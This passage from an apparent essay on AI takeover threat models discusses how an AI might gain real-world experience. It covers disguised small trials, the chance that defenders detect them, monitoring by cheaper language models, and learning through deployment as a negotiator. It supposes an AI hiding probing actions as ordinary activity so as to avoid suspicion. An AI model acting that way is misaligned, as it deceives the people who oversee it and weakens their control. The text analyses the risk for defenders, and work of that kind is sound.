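Small trials that pass as ordinary activity would provide some real experience at low risk. A company that changes a few prices learns something about its customers without revealing a strategy. However, reactions to a small move are a poor guide to reactions to a large one. The risk also grows with each trial. If each one has a 5% chance of arousing suspicion, 20 independent trials have a 64% chance of doing so at least once. Defenders can raise that chance by comparing events that look harmless on their own. Kraus suggests having cheap language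 models continuously review what more capable systems write and do.

Finally, an AI might not need to arrange any trials, because people give it experience by putting it to work. Reed expects deployment to supply the data that a data centre lacks. An AI that negotiated for thousands of companies could learn how people bargain, bluff and complain, and its failures would look like ordinary bad deals. One of Reed's readers doubted that the shortage of data was much of an obstacle, since companies will keep deploying AI wherever it is easiest to do so.

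Of the four routes, this one is the hardest for defenders to close, because the experience that makes an AI useful could also make it dangerous. But this experience teaches the AI how people treat a negotiator they have hired or agreed to deal with. They may behave differently towards a system they recognise as hostile, as Diplomacy players did when they knew they were facing a program. Developers can also choose which records of these deals to use in training, and can study them for warning signs. The companies using the AI also learn from these deals what it does well, where it fails, and how it acts without instructions.
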